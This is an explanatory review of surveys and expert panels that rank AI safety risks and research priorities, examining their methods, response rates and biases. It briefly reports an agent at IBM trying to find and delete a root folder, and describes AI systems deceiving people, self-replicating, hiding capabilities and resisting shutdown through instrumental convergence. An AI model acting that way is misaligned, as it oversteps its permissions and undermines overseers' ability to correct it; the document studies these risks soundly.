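# Expert and developer assessments of which AI safety problems are urgent and tractable

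## What these assessments measure and who makes them

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through misuse, faults in the systems themselves, or wider effects on work and society. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the risks this way in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence that began with a 2023 summit of governments. The field includes dozens of separate problems, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, stopping thieves from copying a company's model, or noticing when a model hides what it can do.

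In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) name three things that hold back AI safety research: too little money for the size of the job, too few researchers with the right skills, and uncertainty about which research would reduce risk the most for a given effort. A survey can help reduce that uncertainty. A foundation with $10 million to give away needs to set priorities, and so does a company's safety team planning its next quarter. O'Brien and colleagues warn that without priorities, money and newcomers may go to the most visible laboratories and the most fashionable approaches.

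These assessments ask people for their opinions because many of the feared accidents have not happened yet. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmitigated?* that such risks have no track record from which to calculate a frequency, and that even where accidents do occur, AI systems change so quickly that last year's record is a weak guide to next year's. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": if they act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, and if they wait for better evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Expert ratings can guide decisions in the meantime, but their quality depends on the questions asked and the people who answer them.

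### Five things a rating can measure

"How serious is this problem?" can mean several things, and the answer can depend on which one is meant. Suppose a family moves into an old house in an earthquake zone and has $500 and one free weekend to make it safer.

*Severity* is how bad the harm from a risk is expected to be, on a stated scale and over a stated period. The most severe risk on the family's list is an earthquake that brings down the house, followed closely by a fire. *Importance* is how much harm solving a particular problem would prevent. If the wiring is bad in every room, replacing one frayed cord in the kitchen removes only a little of the fire risk, so the cord scores low on importance even though fire is a severe risk.

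*Tractability* is how much progress a stated amount of extra money or effort would bring. A weekend and $500 would completely fix the loose stair rail but do next to nothing about the earthquake. With $20,000, the family could bolt the house to its foundations, and the earthquake problem would look far more tractable, so a question about tractability has to specify the amount.

*Neglectedness* is how little work is already being done on a problem, and *effectiveness* is how far the existing measures reduce it. People easily confuse the two, but a problem can attract a great deal of work, none of which helps much. For example, smoke detection is hardly neglected in a house with an alarm in every room, but it isn't very effective if half the alarms have dead batteries.

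O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 53 specialists how important and tractable different research areas were. An area counted as important if solving its core challenges and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. It counted as tractable if about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how severe the risks were, on a scale whose top level, "catastrophic", starts at around a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They used a Delphi study, an anonymous survey with several rounds in which experts see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own.

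The two thresholds for loss of life differ by a factor of ten thousand, so a reader cannot compare the rankings directly to find disagreements. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk is, and they state that their priorities therefore rest on perceived danger rather than the resources needed to address it. O'Brien and colleagues did not ask for scores on neglectedness or effectiveness.

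*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) does include neglectedness in its ranking of projects for protecting AI systems from theft and attack and for keeping autonomous AI programs under control. Its *cost-effectiveness* score combines a project's importance, the effort it would take and how far others are already addressing it. The researchers looked up the existing work themselves instead of polling anyone about it. They define importance as how significant an area is for advancing AI security, which is looser than the definition O'Brien and colleagues used because it specifies no number of deaths or dollars.

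Some assessments combine two ratings into one score. O'Brien and colleagues calculate a *promise score* by multiplying mean importance by mean tractability. A *gap score* is a problem's importance rating minus the rating of how effectively people already address it.

### Where urgency comes in

None of these measures is called urgency, but surveys usually include it by setting a time limit. The Delphi experts estimated harm over the five years to September 2030, and O'Brien and colleagues allowed two years for their $10 million to produce results. Saeri and colleagues came closest to asking about urgency directly when they had everyone on the panel pick the three risks they were "most concerned about causing harm over the next 5 years".

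A time limit is a rough measure of urgency because it specifies when a harm would arrive, while urgency depends on when the work has to start. If a harm is ten years away and needs ten years of preparation, the work has to start today. If a harm is a year away and a competent team can fix it in a month, the work can wait for most of that year. A question about the next five years would count only the second harm. Time limits on tractability have a similar effect, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a two-year window disfavors slow research, however valuable. The period an assessment covers also gets shorter as time passes, and more than a year of the Delphi study's five-year period is already over.

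### Turning opinions into numbers

Many surveys use an *agreement scale*, on which respondents rate a statement by choosing one of several ordered answers, usually five, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers score the answers from 1 to 5 and average them to get the *mean*. The *median* is the middle score when all the scores are put in order. If five raters answer 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, the mean is 3.4, which suggests mild agreement, and the median is 5, which suggests strong agreement. Neither shows that the group split three to two.

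The mean rating is unstable when there are few raters. O'Brien and colleagues kept research areas in their ranking with as few as three raters, and if one of three raters changes a score from 5 to 2, the mean falls by a whole point.

An agreement scale also records how firmly people accept a statement, which differs from how large they think the effect is. Someone who believes that solving problem A would save a thousand lives and solving problem B would save a million could strongly agree that each would significantly reduce the risk of a disaster with more than 100 deaths, and so give both a 5. Saeri and colleagues avoided this limitation in their severity question by having each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and they report the mean answers. For other questions, such as how vulnerable an industry is to a risk, they used ordinary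 five-point scales and report medians.

A respondent may also decline to give a number. In a *don't-know answer*, the person says explicitly that they cannot rate an item, whereas someone who skips the item may only have run out of time. O'Brien and colleagues allowed both.

### Three kinds of rater

**Outside experts** rated the problems in the surveys described so far. They know the research. O'Brien and colleagues began with researchers who were first authors on the papers they had cited as examples of each research area. These researchers should know what others have tried and what it took. Such experts see far less of what happens inside companies, unless they work for one.

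Experts who have spent a decade on a subject have reason to believe that it matters and that more money would help. O'Brien and colleagues asked everyone to rate only their own areas, partly in the hope that this bias would be about equally large in every area, so that the areas could still be compared. That works if specialists in different areas are equally biased towards their own, which nobody could check because the answers were anonymous. Saeri and colleagues worry that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more alarmed than their peers.

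Some of the people who make these assessments have a commercial interest in them. Three of the people behind *AI Security Priorities*, including its first author, work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems for developers and governments. The paper's recommendations include specifications for this kind of testing, and its disclosure statement acknowledges that the company could profit. Workshop participants, not the authors, gave the scores, though Irregular's staff helped design the workshop. RAND, the research organisation that co-wrote the paper, had reviewers with no financial stake look for signs of influence.

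Some assessments have outside experts grade companies on their conduct. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers gave letter grades to nine AI companies. Bengio and colleagues observed in February 2026 that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, so outside grades are almost the only check on many practices.

Graders can compare companies side by side, which no insider can do, but they mostly work from what the companies choose to publish. The Institute concedes that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, since a company that does careful work in private may look much like one that does nothing. It left out some practices, such as spending on security to protect a model from theft, because they are so rarely public.

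The Institute is a nonprofit that exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it wants the grades to put reputational pressure on companies. It chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and they volunteered their time. Some are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. Companies with bad grades will still bring up this campaigning, though it reflects a point of view rather than a financial stake, and qualified reviewers with no point of view would be hard to find.

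*Unmitigated?* takes a similar but more mechanical approach. Its researchers used a language model to record which of 24 AI risks 200 large companies acknowledge in their public documents, and people reviewed every result. The researchers warn that disclosure can mislead, since a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, to keep a competitive advantage, or mention a risk for show. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for this study and the Delphi study. The bank reviewed both designs but, according to the researchers, had no influence on the data or the analysis.

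**Developers describing their own work.** A *self-report* is a person's or company's account of its own conduct or results, unchecked by others. Developers usually know more about their own work than anyone else does. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. One described an agent that the company's security team had flagged for trying to find and delete a root folder, the top of a computer's file system. Outsiders would be unlikely to learn of this from company policies.

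Developers know which safeguards they installed, but the people Lee and colleagues interviewed lacked reliable ways to find out whether those safeguards worked. They also had products to ship, and business concerns shaped which risks they dealt with first. They were building products on top of AI models, so their work differed from that of a *frontier developer*, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models.

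A company's stake in the results is clearer when it answers officially. The Future of Life Institute sent all nine companies a 35-question survey, and five replied. Their answers became part of the evidence for their own grades. The Institute has to assume that official accounts are true because it cannot verify individual claims, so an outside grade can depend partly on self-reports.

A rater's employer does not determine whether a rating is an expert assessment or a self-report. Many of the 53 specialists worked in industry. An engineer at an AI company gives an expert assessment when rating the importance of a research area, but a self-report when rating how well their own team handles it, and a reader should treat the two answers differently.

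### The main studies

| Study | When | Who rated | What they rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | December 2024 to March 2025 | 53 specialists | Importance and tractability of 105 research areas |
| Saeri and colleagues, Delphi study, MIT and University of Queensland | September to November 2025 | 272 experts | Severity of 24 risks, who is vulnerable to them, who is responsible |
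| Saeri and colleagues, company documents, MIT and University of Queensland | Early 2026 | The researchers, with a language model | Whether 200 large companies acknowledge the same 24 risks |
| Future of Life Institute | Evidence up to June 3, 2026 | Seven reviewers | Safety practices of nine AI companies |
| Lee and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University and IBM | Paper of June 2026 | 35 IBM developers | Risks and safeguards in their own products |
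| Gekker and colleagues, Irregular, RAND and others | Paper of July 2026 | 14 workshop participants, plus seven experts on difficulty | Importance and cost-effectiveness of AI security projects |

O'Brien and colleagues collected their last survey response in March 2025, so the ratings predate some difficulties raised by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their report noted these difficulties when it came out that May.

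## Which problems are listed and who is asked

A problem can be missing from a ranking because it arose too late, because nobody put it on the list, or because too few people who could rate it replied. The last two happened in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. Respondents suggested 16 research areas that the list lacked. The list included fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, but so few people rated those areas that none of them appears in the results.

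### Writing the list

O'Brien and colleagues started from a 2024 overview by Anwar and colleagues of unsolved safety problems in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. About 15 experts suggested additions and cuts, and the researchers themselves decided on the final list of 105 areas in 20 categories. They included only technical work and favoured work on a model itself or its immediate surroundings, such as the computers it runs on and the tools that monitor it. They left out governance and social questions to keep the survey to one kind of solution.

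That rule limits which projects respondents can choose. In the AI security agenda of Gekker and colleagues, the project with the highest importance score is a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. The 53 specialists could not choose it because it is a government policy. Someone who saw only their ranking might think that experts prefer technical work to policy, but the list they ranked included no policies.

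To make the security agenda's list, researchers from Irregular and RAND interviewed two government officials, one person from industry and two from nonprofits, and drew up about 60 possible projects from their notes. The 14 workshop participants then proposed more, and the researchers merged duplicates, leaving 68 projects to score. The participants had received the first list before the workshop, so it probably influenced which projects they proposed.

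Saeri and colleagues listed harms instead of remedies. They used the AI Risk Repository, a database in which Slattery and colleagues had collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorted most of them under 24 headings. The headings range from discrimination and loss of privacy to unemployment, environmental damage and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. This is the broadest of the three lists, but each heading covers about 70 documented risks on average. "Weapons & cyberattacks" includes both a government's autonomous weapons programme and a lone person misusing an off-the-shelf AI tool, and a safeguard against the misuse may do nothing about the weapons programme. Headings also overlap, so an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both "weapons & cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

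A subject's rank depends partly on how finely the list divides it. When all the Delphi experts picked their three top concerns, the largest share, 26.8%, picked weapons and cyberattacks. Disinformation and influence was picked by 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer share a common set of facts, by 21.6%. A single heading covering these last two would have come first if at least a quarter of the people who picked loss of consensus reality had not also picked disinformation and influence. Gekker and colleagues had the same problem with three projects on sharing information about threats and incidents, which were so alike that the team merged them after the scoring.

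One of the 24 risks is AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves might suffer harm, but the survey could not measure it properly. The severity scale described ten kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial loss and damage to democratic norms, but no harms to AI systems. Experts told the researchers that they struggled to apply the scale to AI welfare. Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant.

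### Asking without a list

A team at University College London avoided or at least postponed these choices by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The researchers worked in industry, universities and government in over 90 countries. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes how the team tried sorting the answers automatically, then went back to reading and labelling them by hand. Karanam did most of the labelling over one summer.

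The team labelled 3,718 answers. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, which the team defined as the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, came sixteenth with 3.4%. Answers to the open question also included worries that the Delphi study has no heading for, such as hype (5.1%) and the public's misunderstanding of AI (5.4%).

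When a survey asks an open question, the person who labels the answers still has to make a list of problems. Karanam reports separate figures for existential risk, for keeping AI aligned with human values and under control (4.0%), for the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and for people's loss of agency (1.0%). These add up to 10.4%, almost level with malicious use, though the true combined share is probably somewhat lower because one answer could carry several labels. Karanam combines four other labels, for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and finds that nearly a quarter of answers mention at least one of them. Both groupings are reasonable, but the choice between them greatly affects how marginal the fear of losing control of AI appears.

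The figures support Karanam's conclusion that most researchers are not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. The article's subtitle suggests that they are not concerned about the existential threat at all, but a question about what worries people *most* cannot show that. A researcher who answers "jobs" may also think that extinction is a real possibility.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came from Singapore's attempt to get experts to agree on a text. More than 100 people from 13 countries met there on May 18 and 19, 2026, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and officials from government safety institutes. Three lead writers, Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, updated a 2025 version using the *International AI Safety Report* and other recent lists of priorities. Participants commented on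 the draft in several rounds, in writing and in person. Like the survey of specialists, the Consensus covers technical research but not policy research.

Its executive summary calls three groups of research "critical given developments over the last year": preventing and withstanding misuse, making openly downloadable models safer, and testing and controlling AI systems that resist oversight. It does not score or rank them. O'Brien and colleagues had already noted that the 2025 version did not rank research directions either.

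The 2026 text has sections for seven policy areas, most with about five research directions, and then a further set of directions that apply to all of them. This breadth is probably a consequence of the method, since in a room of 100 people it is easier to add a topic than to tell the person who works on it that it should be removed. A foundation with $10 million would learn a lot about what to consider and very little about what to leave out. The text does sometimes describe what holds a field back, which a reader could not learn from a number. On child sexual abuse material, for instance, its contributors judged the science to be fairly mature and the main obstacle to be getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot remove.

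### Who answers

Most people who receive these surveys do not reply, whether they are safety specialists or members of the wider machine learning profession. Two further surveys went to the wider profession. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts what they believed about the dangers of advanced AI and how well they knew the research on it. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked authors at two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, about how society should manage the technology.

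| Study | Whom the researchers approached | Invited | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Mainly authors of papers cited as examples of each research area | 515 | 53 (about 10%) |
| Saeri and colleagues, tracked invitations | Authors, conference attendees and referrals, and people they nominated | 826 | 163 (20%) |
| Saeri and colleagues, other routes | Volunteers through a public form, and professional contacts | Not known | About 109 |
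| Gekker and colleagues, first interviews | Senior people reached through professional networks | 30 | 5 (17%) |
| Gekker and colleagues, workshop | People from industry, government and civil society | Not given | 14 |
| Gekker and colleagues, effort scores | People who had missed the workshop, and others able to judge effort | About 20 | 7 (about 35%) |
| Karanam | AI researchers in over 90 countries | Not given | 3,718 answers |
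| Field | Mostly NeurIPS authors | 1,090 | 111 (10%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 3,030 | 524 (17%) |

The low response rate may have skewed the results, because the people who replied may think differently from those who didn't. Two in five of the Delphi experts came through the public form or through contacts, and volunteers may be more alarmed than their peers. To qualify, experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk. That requirement excludes people who know nothing about the subject, but it also favours those who already thought AI risk was worth working on.

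Field's results show how much the mix of respondents can matter. Respondents used a five-point scale to rate their agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The average was 3.27 among academics, 3.57 among people in industry, and 1.57 among safety researchers. The overall average was 3.13, which is slight agreement. A panel split evenly between academics and safety researchers would have averaged about 2.4, which is disagreement. The size of the gap is uncertain because Field surveyed only a handful of safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also belonged to.

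Field argues that AI experts fall into two camps. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. These camps are loose tendencies, because Field found them by looking for answers that went together and counted correlations as low as 0.25. Many people hold a mixture of views. Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%), and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least about a fifth agreed with both.

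Field also tested whether respondents knew the main ideas of AI safety. One is *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as their own survival, whatever their final goal is. For example, a system built only to win at chess would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot win once it is off. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of the idea, but the detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

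The people who knew least about ideas such as instrumental convergence were also the least worried, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But knowing about instrumental convergence explained only about 5% of the variation in how overstated people thought the risks were. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Field had each respondent read one of four short texts chosen at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and opinions barely changed. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of doubt, the warnings should have had more effect, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

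### Rating your own field

Recruiting people through their papers probably strengthens specialists' bias towards their own subject, because those who lost faith in a method have mostly moved on to other work. O'Brien and colleagues also told respondents that their answers would help guide funders, so they knew that a high rating might bring money to their field.

The evidence on whether this inflated the ratings is mixed. Of the 53 specialists, 52 found at least one research area that they considered both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues read this as broad optimism about the opportunities, but it could also mean that nearly everyone had a favourite. However, some areas received low ratings even from the specialists who had volunteered to rate them. For example, ten specialists in supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check gave one technique in that category, training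 models on feedback from other models, an average of only 2.8 for tractability.

This last finding is weaker than it looks, because respondents chose whole categories and then rated each area inside them. Specialists may have rated their own techniques generously and related or rival ones harshly. O'Brien and colleagues propose asking future respondents to state their specialism, which would let researchers check for this bias.

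The Delphi study points weakly in the other direction. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked twentieth of 24 risks in severity, as judged by experts who claimed knowledge of that subject, but eighth when the whole panel picked its top concerns. The specialists seem to have been less alarmed than everyone else, although the two rankings measure different things.

Researchers can keep respondents from picking favourites by choosing which issues each person rates. Zhang and colleagues showed each person five issues drawn at random from a list of 13 and asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage them carefully. But the ratings hardly differed, with almost every issue scoring around 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. Perhaps the issues all mattered about equally, or perhaps people could not tell them apart outside their own field.

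The random draw led respondents to rate some subjects that received little attention elsewhere. Preventing bias in criminal justice and protecting data privacy were among the five highest-rated issues. Most of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents also came from machine learning or computer science, but hardly any chose fairness or privacy when they could pick their own subjects. The surveys were more than five years apart and defined importance differently, so the profession's interests may have changed. Even so, the absence of those subjects from the 2025 ranking is weak evidence that machine learning researchers think them unimportant.

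Zhang and colleagues also asked whether AI safety should have higher priority, and 68% said yes. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had put a similar question to authors from the same conferences in 2016, and just under half wanted more priority for safety research. The two surveys defined AI safety differently, so part of the rise may come from the wording. Both are now mainly of historical interest, since even the later one dates from autumn 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

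Recent assessments that agree may be less independent than they appear, because some of the same people worked on more than one. At least eight names, including Casper's, appear on both the Delphi study's author list and the Singapore Consensus's list of contributors. Many of the Delphi study's authors also served on its panel. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, which draws on that report.

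## How experts rate the severity of each risk

Saeri and colleagues wanted a single scale on which readers could compare a voice-cloning scam with a biological weapon. They also needed to survey hundreds of people without putting them in one room, where the most senior or confident might sway the rest.

### Three rounds of answers

In September 2025, the experts gave their first ratings and could add their reasons. In October, Saeri and colleagues sent them charts of the group's answers, the written reasons with names removed, and summaries prepared with help from language models. The experts could then revise their ratings. The researchers repeated this in November with the October answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

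The written reasons help people notice when they have misread a question rather than disagreed about the answer. Some experts changed their minds. One expert, whose comment Saeri and colleagues published, first thought schools and universities "minimally vulnerable" to failures among interacting AI programs, but moved them to "highly vulnerable" after reading what others had written.

The chart left out names but still showed where the majority stood, so some experts may have moved towards that view just to fit in. The researchers also filled in each expert's earlier answers to save them work, so an unchanged rating could mean that the expert reconsidered and kept it, or that they clicked through without reconsidering.

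### Five levels of harm

Experts judged harm on a scale from 1 to 5, with descriptions for ten areas ranging from physical injury to privacy. Three of the ten areas look like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No violations or minor ones |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
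| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

One expert asked where to put a loss of $50 billion, which is too large for level 4 and too small for level 5. Level 5 originally started at $10 billion, but people who tested the survey thought that was too low, and estimates of existing yearly damage already exceeded it. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion and decided against adding a sixth level because it would have made the task harder.

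According to MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, experts were to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm at the highest level that applied. A risk that would kill nobody but cost $150 billion would therefore be rated catastrophic.

Each expert split 100 percentage points among the levels. Suppose someone puts 5% on level 1, 15% on level 2, 30% on level 3, 30% on level 4 and 20% on level 5. The expected severity is each level multiplied by its probability, all added together:

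(0.05 × 1) + (0.15 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.30 × 4) + (0.20 × 5) = 3.45

MIT FutureTech's online chart *Severity × Likelihood* uses this calculation to place the 24 risks. The researchers average the results across experts to get each risk's mean severity, and average the share on level 5 to get its chance of catastrophe.

Expected severity is calculated as if the levels on the scale were evenly spaced, but each level in the money column is about a hundred times larger than the one before. A risk that an expert is certain will do level 3 harm scores 3, and so does a risk that the expert thinks has an even chance of doing level 1 or level 5 harm. The first would cost at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion, 500 times as much. For anyone who wants to prevent the largest losses, the chance of catastrophe is therefore a better guide than the mean.

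The scale also makes low scores hard to give, because it covers the whole world for five years and a single death anywhere is enough for level 3. Several experts gave the lower levels little or no weight because they believed AI had already done more harm than that. This is probably one reason the typical score is around "substantial".

### The highest-rated risks

The main results assume "business as usual", in which companies and governments carry on as they are and add no further safeguards aimed at AI. In that scenario, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. These five had the highest mean severity:

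| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with extra precautions | Experts claiming knowledge of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 7% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% | 80 |
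| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | 5 to 10% | 71 |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities of AI systems, such as deceiving people or spreading copies of themselves, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or a system's own conduct. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, while deliberate propaganda is a separate category.

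The researchers calculated the intervals by *bootstrapping*. They drew many new panels at random from the real one, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated the average each time. Each interval covers the middle 95% of those averages. It shows how much the result depends on who was on the panel, but not whether the panel was right or how much individual experts disagreed, which was a great deal in the case of catastrophe.

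The five mean scores lie within 0.05 of each other, so their order means almost nothing. Ranking by the chance of catastrophe would change which risks are in the top five. Experts put that chance at about 17% for AI misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with human ones, and about 14% for governance failure. Both figures are higher than the one for false information, which has a high mean because experts put so much weight on the middle of the scale.

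The 18 risks overlap, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. One engineered pandemic, for example, could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and governance failure at once. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, the researchers advise against merging the figures into one. Still, anyone who accepts the 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities must accept at least that chance of some AI catastrophe.

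### What the panel meant by catastrophe

The 21.5% chance of catastrophe includes outcomes other than a million deaths, because catastrophic harm in any one of the ten areas counts, and some experts thought that ordinary economic damage would qualify. One expert, quoted by Saeri and colleagues, claimed that AI-assisted scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", which comes to $100 billion over five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for one year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if the future was going well overall.

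Experts could also disagree about the baseline for measuring harm. One asked whether the harm from a medical formula that underestimates some patients' need for a kidney transplant should be measured against perfect care or against the care they would otherwise have received. The survey did not settle this, so two people with identical beliefs about the future could give quite different answers.

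The researchers describe the 10% mark as a reference point for comparing risks and note that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. But they still rely on it in their public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that most risk-governance frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". The paper cites two frameworks for this claim, both American guidelines on dam safety. A rule designed for sudden, deadly dam failures is much less obviously suited to fraud losses that accumulate slowly, though these may also deserve a strong response.

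Forecasting tournaments, in which participants put probabilities on future events, have produced far lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues report that these range from 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. They respond that the definitions differ, because one tournament counted only events with around 800 million deaths, while their own study used a threshold of 1 million. This must explain part of the gap, but nobody can say how much, because the panel gave one probability for all kinds of catastrophe. The 21.5% could mostly reflect the risk of economic losses, with a small chance of mass death, or the reverse.

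They also argue that the panel's figures are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting websites. That is weak reassurance, because a 10% chance and a 1% chance also differ by a factor of ten. They acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). They chose specialists because generalists may not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. As with O'Brien and colleagues' specialists, the ranking is reliable only if every group exaggerated by about the same amount.

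### How much precautions would help

Experts then rated each risk again under a second scenario, "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. Mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Experts still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralization (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The environmental harm figure is less certain than the others because only 34 experts claimed knowledge of that subject.

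The drop between the scenarios is an indirect measure of tractability. A large drop could mean that experts expect sensible precautions to work well on that risk. Saeri and colleagues say it could also mean that precautions are already under way, or that the risk started higher and had further to fall. They state that their design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Comparing proportional declines helps a little in assessing the third possibility. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics. Because competitive dynamics started lower, its decline was 58%, compared with 44% for dangerous capabilities and 39% for power centralization. A higher starting point cannot explain why competitive dynamics had the largest proportional decline.

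One expert thought the race would be easy to slow down, since AI developers could, for example, set up a jointly owned insurance company and use it to police each other. The scenario may also have made the problem look easier than it is. Racing is dangerous because companies and countries skip precautions when their rivals might, but the scenario required experts to assume that they take them. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the study's lead researchers, tells Burnham that competitive dynamics are a risk that creates other risks. If he is right, the panel's 7% depends heavily on an assumption that might not hold in a real race.

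The scenario had no list of measures and, unlike O'Brien and colleagues' question about tractability, no budget. The researchers kept it short because they thought a figure such as a share of GDP would mean little even to experts. They acknowledge that people may have imagined different policies.

Asking the same people to rate a risk with and without precautions may also lead them to lower their rating for the case with precautions, since leaving it unchanged would imply that precautions are useless. One expert noticed that the shift for overreliance on AI was about five percentage points and wondered how much of it came from a preference for round numbers. The drop was statistically significant for every risk, which shows that experts consistently expected precautions to help but is not evidence that they would.

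The business-as-usual scenario assumes that nobody adds an AI-specific safeguard for five years, and the pragmatic-mitigations scenario assumes a general effort that may not happen, so neither is a forecast. An expert's prediction would probably fall between the two.

### Who should act and who gets hurt

The panel also used two five-point scales to rate how vulnerable each of seven groups is to a risk and how responsible each is for addressing it. Vulnerability combined exposure (how much a group depends on or deals with AI systems) and sensitivity (how badly the harm would hurt it). Responsibility combined a group's obligation to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm.

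For nearly all the risks, experts gave AI users and other people affected by AI a median vulnerability rating of 4 or 5. The people affected had a median responsibility rating of only 2 or 3. Developers of general-purpose models had a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for most risks, as did governance bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. Companies that supply computing power and data were among the least vulnerable groups. The experts considered information, national security and finance the most exposed industries.

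Saeri and colleagues counted a result as a consensus when at least 90% of ratings lay within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it, though the paper's supplement gives the second threshold as more than 50%. Of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings, 81% reached consensus, compared with 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. Agreement should be harder to reach at the top of the scale, because only ratings of 4 and 5 are within one point of a median of 5, while 2, 3 and 4 are all within one point of a median of 3. Part of the agreement at the top may come from the scale ending at 5, since people who would have chosen a 6 had to choose a 5.

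The researchers think that disagreements about responsibility, unlike those about vulnerability, are mostly about values rather than facts, so more data would not settle them. One expert rated governance bodies only minimally responsible for AI-assisted fraud, arguing that a judge is not responsible for crimes in the way a criminal is. Another argued that chatbot makers owe nothing to displaced call-centre workers, just as solar panel makers owe nothing to coal miners. On this view, the employers who adopt the technology should look after the workers. Experts gave a single rating for responsibility, which made such disputes harder to interpret because an expert may think that a government has a duty to act but lacks the ability.

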